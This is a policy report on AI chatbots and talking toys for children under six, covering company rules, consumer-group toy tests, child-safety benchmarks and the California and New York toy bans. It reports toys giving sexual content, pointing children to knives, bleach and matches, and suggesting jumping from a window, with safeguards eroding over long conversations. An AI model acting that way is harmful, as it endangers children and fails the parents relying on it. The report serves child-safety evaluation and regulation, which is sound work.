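OpenAI already has some of the rules that young children need, but it wrote them for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. The app also reminds teenagers to take breaks and consistently identifies itself as AI. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), the model should take extra care when a user wants it to keep unsafe behaviour secret. Both documents cover ages 13 to 17. OpenAI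 bars younger children from ChatGPT, according to heise online's *Youth protection*, which explains why the rules leave them out but doesn't help a three-year-old who already has access to a phone.

Anthropic requires users of its own app to be 18 or over, but it lets other companies build products for minors on its models. It asks those companies to use safeguards such as age checks, content filters and monitoring, and it may give them ready-made hidden instructions for child safety. The companies must also tell users that they are talking to AI. Under the usage policy, a notice in the product's interface is enough. A twelve-year-old can read that notice but a preschooler can't, so a product for preschoolers should say it aloud.

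Google lets children under 13 use its Gemini chatbot if a parent turns it on. It warns parents that its filters aren't perfect and asks them to help the child understand that Gemini is "an AI tool, not a person to confide in". An email to parents, quoted in 9to5Google's *Gemini app coming soon to kids, parents can manage with Family Link* (2025), suggested reminding children that Gemini can't feel emotions. This is good advice, but it leaves the explanation to parents, who won't be there for every conversation. Common Sense Media's *Gemini Under 13* found that the service still shares inappropriate content, and recommends using it only in moderation and with direct supervision.

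UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children, updated its *Guidance on AI and children* in 2025. The guidance sets out ten requirements, such as safety, privacy and transparency, and now also covers AI companions. UNICEF's *Child Centric AI* is more specific about behaviour. It says that children are not small adults, and that a system should adapt its tone and authority to their stage of development and avoid unqualified confidence. Developers would still have to work out how to apply this to a three-year-old.

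The University of Cambridge researchers want limits on how far toys encourage young children to befriend or confide in them. They also ask manufacturers to test toys with children and consult safeguarding specialists before release. Gibson asks designers to consider how a child would play with the toy alongside a parent or sibling. The American Psychological Association's chief executive, whom OpenAI quotes, asks developers to be more protective of younger users but doesn't give ages.

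| Organisation | Ages its guidance covers | What it says about children under six |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 to 17 | Nothing specific, as it bars under-13s |
| Anthropic | All minors, through other companies' products | Nothing specific |
| Google | Under 13, with a parent's permission | Includes them in the under-13 group |
| UNICEF | All children | Systems should adapt to each stage of development |
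| American Psychological Association | Children and adolescents | More protection for younger users |
| American Academy of Pediatrics | All children | AI toys aren't safe enough for babies, according to Munzer |
| Canadian Paediatric Society | All children | No AI toys under age five |
| Common Sense Media | All children | No AI toys at age five and under |
| University of Cambridge | Up to age five | Limit befriending and confiding, and play with the toy together |

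The companies that build AI models have written their most precise rules for teenagers, while the organisations whose guidance covers young children mostly advise parents and toymakers. OpenAI would need to add little to extend its rule about feelings to anyone who sounds like a young child.

### Three positions on access

Some experts think the youngest children shouldn't use conversational AI at all. Andreana Castellanos, whose company Afinidata uses AI to advise parents, said on the same Brookings panel as Munzer that she would ban it for her own children until they were three. Suskind bases her argument on studies in which robots activated social regions in the brains of 6-month-olds in the same way as people did. She concludes that machines can now get past the "social gate" that has kept babies learning only from people.

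That conclusion goes too far, because a similar brain response isn't the same as learning. Hirsh-Pasek says, more cautiously, that researchers have studied how devices disrupt and displace time with people, but don't yet know whether AI companions could "derail" social development by replacing a human partner. She is involved in a study with the University of California, Berkeley, on whether such machines fool children.

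The best argument for banning conversational AI for young children is that there is no good evidence that children under three gain anything from it, and people can provide anything a toddler would miss without it. The argument is weaker for five-year-olds, because voice agents have improved story comprehension at that age, and for children who would otherwise be watching television. A ban is also hard to enforce on a parent's phone, so general assistants need rules for young children even if every expert advises against letting children talk to them.

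A second group would let children use narrow learning agents with an adult. In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Different but complementary*, Ying Xu, who ran the smart-speaker reading experiments, argues that well-designed AI can add a source of learning different from what family, teachers and friends provide. Munzer sees promise in this for preschoolers and older children. In the designs she describes, a language model interprets a child's answer, but the system then chooses its reply from a few that people recorded in advance. She says these research systems aren't on the market yet, and that most commercial AI isn't ready for children's learning.

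Makers can check recorded replies in advance, but few will fit a child's unexpected remarks. A system that uses recorded replies therefore needs an adult sitting beside the child, ready to take over.

Hirsh-Pasek would judge products that complement learning separately from those that act as social companions. A toy that teaches the alphabet but also says it missed the child is best treated as a companion. She gives parents five questions to ask about any product: whether the child is active, whether the product is engaging or distracting, whether the child will understand it, whether it involves another person, and whether it is fun. She also asks whether the play is 90% child and 10% toy or the reverse, and a talkative toy could do worse on that test than a silent one.

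She also advises parents to use only "closed" systems, meaning ones that can't release the child's information to the wider internet. Munzer uses "closed loop" for a system with a fixed set of replies. Parents should ask about both, because a toy that plays only recorded replies could still send the child's voice to an advertising company.

The third position is that AI should help only the caregiver. Melissa Boteach of Zero to Three, an American nonprofit for infants and toddlers, treats this as a principle for public policy, and Munzer suggests it to families who are curious about AI. With Afinidata, for example, a parent gives a child's age over WhatsApp, and an algorithm chooses a simple activity written by people, such as painting with water. If a child seems late to crawl, the system alerts a health worker.

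Castellanos says a randomised trial followed children from the age of 5 months to two and a half years. She reports a gain in child development of 0.16 standard deviations, which would move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. By her account, home visits produce about the same gain but cost $600 instead of $41. She runs the company, so an independent repeat would be valuable. The trial took five years, so it must have begun before today's language models existed. It supports sending parents well-chosen activities, but it doesn't show that a chatbot's own advice would work as well.

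A child is unlikely to grow fond of a system that talks only to her parents. But its messages can give a parent another reason to look at a phone while playing with the child, unless the parent reads them before playtime.

For children under three, AI that helps the caregiver has a stronger case than narrow learning agents or social companions. For preschoolers, there is enough evidence for narrow learning agents to justify supervised use and larger trials. Social companions, including those called educational, don't have comparable evidence at any age under six.

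## Product tests and the laws that followed

Most of these rules are only advice, and parents can't easily check whether a toy follows them. NBC News and the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested AI toys in 2025 and 2026. Retailers withdrew several products after the tests. California and New York have banned many AI toys starting in early 2027.

### What PIRG found

U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Trouble in Toyland* (2025), the 40th edition of an annual report better known for finding choking hazards and lead, included four toys with chatbots. Adult researchers talked with three of them for ten minutes to an hour, according to Gamepressure's *These AI chatbots found in toys are ready to teach kids*. The three were Curio's rocket-shaped Grok, the Miko 3 robot and FoloToy's Kumma, a teddy bear that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The toys' safeguards tended to weaken as the conversations went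 on.

FoloToy's Kumma did worst in the tests. It discussed sex at length and told researchers where to find knives and matches, so FoloToy temporarily stopped selling it. NPR's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reported that OpenAI also suspended the company's access to its models.

PIRG tested seven toys in 2026. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes the results for five of the toys in the table. The Miko result comes from Giella's *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (2026).

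| Toy | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Alilo Smart AI Bunny (ages 3 and up) | Gave sexually explicit answers and said where to find bleach, knives and plastic bags |
| GoLabs AI Panda | Gave sexually explicit answers, listed places to find knives and explained how to light a match |
| FoloToy Kumma | Cut off unsuitable conversations, even long ones |
| Miko 3 (ages 5 to 10) | Protested less than before when researchers ended a conversation |
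| Curio Grok | Listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on |
| Ropet Kamomo | Also listened whenever it was on, and took photos in a mode meant to prevent them |

Kumma's improvement suggests that a company can fix much of this within a year if it tries. But Alilo's bunny failed in 2025 and failed again after the company promised a "rigorous" review.

PIRG researchers also applied for developer access at five companies that supply language models. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little beyond an email address and a credit card number, and only Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors, according to Futurism's *Model Behavior*. The researchers then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, each in less than 15 minutes. A small toy company can therefore start selling a talking bear that no one at the model company has looked at.

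### What NBC found, and what the shops did

In November 2026, NBC News tested three of Amazon's top-ranking AI toys. The worst was Contixo's Pixie-Paw, a plush cat sold for children as young as three. When reporters asked about historical atrocities, it described massacres and sexual violence in graphic detail. The other two toys' failures had little to do with safety filters. TechSpot's *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* (2026) reports that the Smile Leizi AI Companion often switched from English to Mandarin for no reason, and that Fitkol's B.B. Hue, a rabbit sold as an educational tool, misspelled "apple" and "sunshine". Tangermann (2026) points out in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* that NBC had reached almost the same conclusions a year earlier.

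Amazon, Walmart, Target and Macy's withdrew the cat, according to TechSpot's *New York just banned talking toys that run on AI chatbots* (2026). Amazon and Walmart also withdrew the Alilo bunny and the GoLabs panda, and Macy's withdrew the bunny. Smile itself withdrew some of its toys.

On 23 November, more than 150 organisations and experts sent a letter asking Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys until independent tests show that they are safe. By early December, Amazon had removed toys from at least eight brands, including Miko and Curio, according to Fairplay, one of the groups behind the letter. Amazon now requires brands to get approval before they list AI toys, as it does for sellers of life jackets and fire extinguishers. Approved toys need content filters, parental controls and a way for parents to review and delete a child's data. Giella reports that Fairplay's Rachel Franz welcomed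 the move but found that a few toys had been missed, and that eBay hadn't done the same.

These tests are good evidence that the failures happen, but not of how often they happen to children. The testers were adults trying to make the toys fail, and few three-year-olds will ask about wartime executions. The household questions are more worrying, because a three-year-old could easily ask where the plastic bags are.

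### Why long conversations go wrong

Each time a child speaks, a toy usually sends its language model the maker's hidden instructions and the whole conversation so far. Suppose the instructions run to 300 words, and the child and toy exchange 100 words a minute. The instructions make up half of what the model receives after three minutes, and about 5% after an hour.

A language model tends to continue in the direction a conversation has been going. If the talk has drifted from camping to campfires to matches, step-by-step instructions for lighting a match fit what came before, so the model may give them even though it would have refused the same request at the start.

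Developers have also tended to train and test safeguards mostly on short exchanges. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of its models' safety training could become less reliable in long conversations. Software may also drop or summarise the oldest text when a conversation gets too long for the model, and a badly built toy could lose its instructions that way.

Long conversations would produce more failures even if the safeguards never weakened, because each reply is another chance to fail. Suppose a toy gives five replies a minute, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously unsuitable. The chance of at least one such reply in *n* replies is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1% after two minutes and 26% after an hour. To show that a toy's safeguards weaken, a tester would have to compare the failure rate per reply early and late in conversations. The published accounts of PIRG's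 tests describe a gradual breakdown but don't give those rates.

A toymaker can reduce both problems by ending sessions early and starting the next one with no history. It can also have a second model check each reply before the toy speaks it. The checker is harder to mislead if it sees only the latest exchange, but it may then miss what makes a reply dangerous. *Sen. Gounardes' Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026), a New York State Senate press release, gives an example. A tester told Miko about jumping off a bunk bed and asked where else to jump from. Miko suggested a tree, a roof or a window, and added a reminder to be safe. A filter for sex or weapons would not catch that reply.

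### Benchmarks for models and scores for toys

Researchers have also tested language models directly by sending them large sets of prompts that a child might use, which is cheaper than buying toys and easier to repeat. But most of these benchmarks concern children older than six. Safe-Child-LLM (Jiao, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) has 200 prompts for ages 7 to 17. MinorBench (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025), which grew out of a chatbot in a middle school, tested whether six models refused unsuitable requests under different hidden instructions. Their performance varied substantially.

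SproutBench (Xing and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the age group this report covers. It has 1,283 prompts, some of them for ages 0 to 6, on risks such as emotional dependency and imitating dangerous behaviour. The researchers tested 47 models and found that those rated as more interactive tended to be less appropriate for the child's age. If that holds for toys, the qualities that make a toy fun to talk to could also make it less suitable. But the prompts are text written for the test, unlike a two-year-old's half-finished sentences garbled by a speech recogniser.

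A toy can score differently from the model it runs on, because the maker adds its own instructions, filters and memory. The best-known figure for finished toys comes from Common Sense Media, which tested Grem, Miko 3 and Bondu and judged 27% of their outputs inappropriate. That percentage depends on what the testers asked, so a child playing normally may not hear unsuitable replies at the same rate.

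Miko told Newsweek that its robot outperforms leading general-purpose models on the company's internal child-safety benchmarks, but its statement included no scores. An outsider would need the prompts, the scoring rules and the results by age to judge that claim.

### What a content test can't detect

A plush rabbit could pass all these tests by never discussing sex or knives, spelling "apple" correctly and ending conversations politely. A three-year-old who plays with it alone for half an hour a day might still learn no words from it, and that play might replace half an hour of talk with her father. A tester can't detect either problem by reading the rabbit's replies.

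Watchdogs have a practical reason to test what toys say. One bad transcript is enough to prove that a toy can give a child dangerous advice, and an adult can produce one in an afternoon. Finding out whether a toy teaches words or displaces conversation takes weeks of research with families. The closest PIRG or NBC came to testing educational value was finding that a toy rabbit couldn't spell.

The testers also spoke like adults, so their tests did not show how the toys respond when they mishear a preschooler. Gabbo answered a sad three-year-old cheerfully because it misheard him. It might have replied well to an adult who said "I'm sad" clearly into the microphone.

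According to the published descriptions, Amazon's approval rules also don't require a company to show that its toy teaches anything, even if it advertises the toy as educational. The rules cover content, parental control and data.

### California's toy ban

California's SB 867 forbids anyone to manufacture, sell or exchange a toy that includes a companion chatbot, or to hold one for sale (GovBuddy, *SB 867*, 2026). The governor signed it on 10 September 2026. The ban starts on 1 January 2027 and expires on 1 January 2031.

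Two definitions determine what the ban covers. A toy is a physical product "designed, marketed, or manufactured for use in play by children under 16". A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by seeming human and sustaining a relationship over many interactions.

Gabbo and similar plush toys fit that description well. But a toy that listens to a five-year-old sound out words, talks about nothing else and forgets each session may not be capable of sustaining a relationship, in which case it could stay on sale. The law therefore comes close to Hirsh-Pasek's distinction between social companions and learning products, although a toymaker can't be sure where a court would draw the line.

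Families can keep toys they already own, since SB 867 bans possession only by people who intend to sell or exchange the toy. Violations carry the same civil liability as violations of California's existing companion chatbot law, which lets an injured person sue for damages.

### New York's toy ban

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's ban on 24 November 2026. The law takes effect 90 days after signing, too late for the holiday season (Hughes, 2026, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*). The final printed bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026), defines a chatbot toy as a children's toy with an "AI companion" embedded in or integrated with it. It uses definitions of "children's toy" and "AI companion" from other laws.

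The term "children's toy" comes from federal product-safety law, where it means a product that the manufacturer designed or intended for play by children of 12 or younger. Toy labels can be misleading. Common Sense Media found cuddly toys labelled 13+ whose advertising featured children aged 3 to 8, and the coalition that wrote to Amazon found listings that promoted toys for three-year-olds but gave an age setting of 16 to 18. Under the federal definition, a label counts only if it is reasonable, and regulators also consider the advertising and what consumers generally think the product is for, so the ban would probably still cover a plush toy labelled 13+.

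The ban's other borrowed term, "AI companion," could leave a larger gap. New York's 2025 law originally defined an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship. The system had to remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a conversation about personal matters. If courts apply that definition strictly, a toy that chats about anything but doesn't remember earlier sessions could remain legal. The governor's office describes the ban more broadly, as covering toys with AI chatbots that use the internet to converse with children.

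| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Children the toy is for | Under 16 | 12 and under |
| Ban starts | 1 January 2027 | 22 February 2027 |
| Ban ends | 1 January 2031 | February 2032 |
| Enforcement | Civil liability, as for companion chatbots | Attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day per violation |

New York's attorney general doesn't have to prove that a toy injured anyone. But the enforcement section allows action only against an "operator", meaning someone who operates or provides the AI companion in a toy. That clearly includes the company that runs the chatbot. A shop that only stocks the toy breaks the ban but could argue that it isn't an operator.

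The bill's sponsor in the New York State Senate, Andrew Gounardes, presented the five-year ban as time for experts to study the toys. An early Senate version required a study by several state agencies, and his June press release still described one. The final printed bill does not require one, so the ban could expire in 2032 with no more evidence than when it began.

### California's rules for chatbots that children can use

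A second California law, SB 1119, regulates companion chatbots instead of banning them. Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. According to the text on GovBuddy, the law applies to any operator that lets children use its chatbot, and defines a child as anyone under 18.

The operator has to set several limits by default, and only a parent can change them. The chatbot can't use earlier conversations in later ones or send push notifications. A child can use it for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. If no parent has linked an account, the limits stay in place.

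The ban on memory still lets a chatbot store what it needs to keep a child safe, identify the user or remember preferences, including educational settings. That seems to let it keep a list of words a boy is practising, but not bring up last week's quarrel with his sister.

The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from:

- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
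- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- praising or flattering the child out of proportion
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to come back often
- asking for purchases as a way to keep the relationship going
- discouraging the child from telling a suitable adult about a health or safety concern
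- encouraging the child to hide how much she uses it.

These rules match much of the advice for preschoolers, and saying "I missed you" would probably break the first one. The act also requires periodic notices that the child is talking to AI, in language and a format a child can understand. From 2028, operators have to test every two years whether children and parents can find and use the safety features.

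Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue over actual harm, though emotional harm counts only if it is serious distress. Operators will also need independent audits, the first by 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, probably including most AI toy startups, are exempt until 2032.

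### Two hours a day for a two-year-old

SB 1119 sets the same time limits for a toddler as for a seventeen-year-old, and the limits do not seem to be based on research on young children. In 2016, the American Academy of Pediatrics advised no more than an hour a day of screen media for ages 2 to 5. The longest chatbot session the limits permit would take up that entire hour and last about three times as long as the ELLA storytelling robot's daily maximum.

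The two-hour limit also allows a two-year-old who is awake for 12 hours to spend a sixth of that time with the chatbot. The limit applies separately to each operator, so two products from different companies could legally take up four hours.

The act's one-hour session limit does little to stop safeguards from weakening during a conversation. The failures in PIRG's 2025 tests occurred in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour, which the act would allow. The act refers to the "degradation" of safety measures and mentions limits on the number of exchanges as one possible control, but only in a clause about memory for users aged 16 and 17.

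Lawmakers evidently had teenagers in mind, since much of the act concerns suicide, self-harm and romantic role-play. New York's separate law on companion chatbots, which Hochul signed in October 2026, also covers everyone under 18. It bans a dozen "unsafe" features from 1 January 2027, according to Levy (2026) in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that providers must offer several ways to check users' ages and must delete the age data afterwards.

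Lower limits for the youngest children would be easy to write but hard to enforce in a general app, because California's age signal doesn't distinguish toddlers from older children.

### The phone and the kitchen speaker

The toy bans don't cover phones, the devices that toddlers are most likely to pick up. A phone isn't a toy under either law, and neither is a chatbot app, even if it uses the same language model as a banned teddy bear. SB 1119 may apply to the app, but if a three-year-old borrows her father's phone, the phone's age signal will identify the user as an adult.

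An ordinary kitchen speaker isn't a toy either, because nobody designs or markets it for play. A speaker sold for children, perhaps with a cartoon face and a library of games, is harder to classify. California's definition of a companion chatbot exempts a stand-alone voice assistant only if it doesn't sustain a relationship over many interactions and isn't likely to provoke an emotional response. The old Alexa, which set timers and played songs, fits that exemption fairly well, but a newer assistant that remembers a child and chats with her may not.

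The bans could therefore move some conversations from toys to phones. A parent who can't buy a talking rabbit may instead give the child a phone with a general assistant that has no settings for children. AI companions marketed to adults stayed on sale on Amazon after the company removed the children's toys. How much substitution will happen is unclear. A child may also use a toy in ways she wouldn't use a phone, since parents buy the toy for her and may leave it in her bedroom.

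### Washington, London and Brussels

No federal law specifically restricts AI toys. Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* (2026) mentions a federal bill on the subject and a Maryland bill that died. Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back* describes another federal proposal, the GUARD Act, which would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors on any device. The act would cover apps, which the toy bans do not, at least where a company can tell that the user is a child.

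Members of Congress have also tried to get the Federal Trade Commission to act under existing law. In March 2026, two senators asked it to investigate whether Mattel and other companies were deceptively marketing unsuitable AI toys (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children*, 2026). The commission was already looking into seven large chatbot developers. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, but California and New York went ahead with regulation.

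Britain has no equivalent ban. The Alliance 4 Children, a British campaign group, helped organise the November letter to Amazon and eBay. Its co-chief executive, J. Paul Wright, told Newsweek that the UK government already has the power to act but hasn't used it. For now, the official advice to British parents is to keep AI toys away from under-fives, and the safety labels the Cambridge researchers proposed have not been introduced.

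European Union rules are broader but less specific. The AI Act prohibits AI that exploits people's vulnerability because of their age in ways likely to cause significant harm. Brookings describes the Act as banning "voice-activated toys that encourage dangerous behaviour in children", but that phrase is an illustration of the general rule. A toy that urged a child to jump out of a window would be an obvious candidate for the ban, but one that only bored her or took up her evenings would not.

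The EU's new toy safety regulation may eventually matter more, because it requires manufacturers of digital toys to consider risks to children's mental health. Most of it doesn't apply until August 2030.

### Objections to the bans

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, and the Toy Association, which represents American toymakers, have objected to this kind of legislation. Between them, they argue that it sacrifices the benefits of AI toys, covers too much and ignores existing privacy law.

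The National (2025) reports that even PIRG thinks chatbots could give children personalised support in their learning. But the best results with preschoolers come from scripted reading agents, while the bans are aimed at toys that act as companions. The benefit families give up with those toys is hoped for but has not been demonstrated.

A better version of this objection is that neither ban exempts research. A university laboratory in California that built a talking rabbit for a trial with toddlers might count as manufacturing a banned toy. The laws may therefore obstruct studies that could show whether the bans are needed. Lawmakers could fix this by adding one sentence to exempt supervised trials with ethical approval.

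Whether California's ban is too broad depends on the child's age. Klein reports that Common Sense Media, whose advice is among the strictest, recommends "extreme caution" for ages 6 to 13 and no AI toys for younger children. The ban extends to toys for fifteen-year-olds, who can legally use ChatGPT. A ban limited to toys for children under six would fit the evidence better. But a company could then relabel a plush rabbit "6+" and sell it to the same families, so a somewhat higher age limit makes the law easier to enforce.

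Existing privacy law protects young children by generally requiring American companies to get a parent's consent before recording them, but it can't prevent every leak. Miko has a children's privacy certification, yet the New York State Senate says two US senators found a public website where anyone could download thousands of items of data about children's interactions with its robot. Privacy law also doesn't address whether a toy gives good advice or replaces conversation with parents.

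Toymakers say their own safeguards are enough. Curio told the Associated Press, in a story carried by CKOM, that it had designed its guardrails meticulously and encourages parents to monitor their children's conversations. Monitoring may catch a shocking reply after the child has heard it. Reading a transcript in the evening is also quite different from sitting on the floor and joining in.

### Which rules rest on research about children

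The publicity for the toy bans has mostly been about what the toys say. Hochul spoke of toys that say harmful things and use explicit language. Some of these failures can be fixed, as Kumma's improvement suggests, so they are a better reason to test toys before sale than to keep every companion toy off the market for four or five years.

The sponsors also gave developmental reasons. Gounardes's office argued that the toys create emotional attachment and replace human interaction, which deprives children of chances to build social skills. The worry is reasonable, but nobody has measured either effect for AI toys. His office also said that children under five can't distinguish AI from humans. That claim is too strong, because few of the 3- to 6-year-olds whom Xu and Warschauer interviewed took a voice assistant for a human, which is a different mistake from thinking that a machine is alive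 or has feelings.

| Provision | Main reason for it | Evidence for children under six |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on companion toys | Content failures and developmental worries | Tests document the failures, but no study has measured effects on attachment or family talk |
| No claims of emotion | Developmental | Children aged 4 to 9 shared more with a robot that seemed to have feelings |
| No claims of a special bond | Developmental | None directly; a precaution |
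| No excessive flattery | Developmental | None directly; research on flattering chatbots didn't test young children |
| Memory off by default | Both | Older children, aged 6 to 9, wanted to befriend a robot that could remember, among other abilities |
| One hour per session, two per day | Limiting heavy use | No study supports these particular limits |
| Bars on sexual and self-harm content | Content failures | Tests found sexual content in toys sold for three-year-olds |

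Of the provisions in SB 1119, the rule against claiming emotion has the strongest support from developmental research, though the evidence comes from videos of simple robots. A child also loses very little under this rule. The time limits have the weakest support, and they most directly affect how much a toddler talks with her family.
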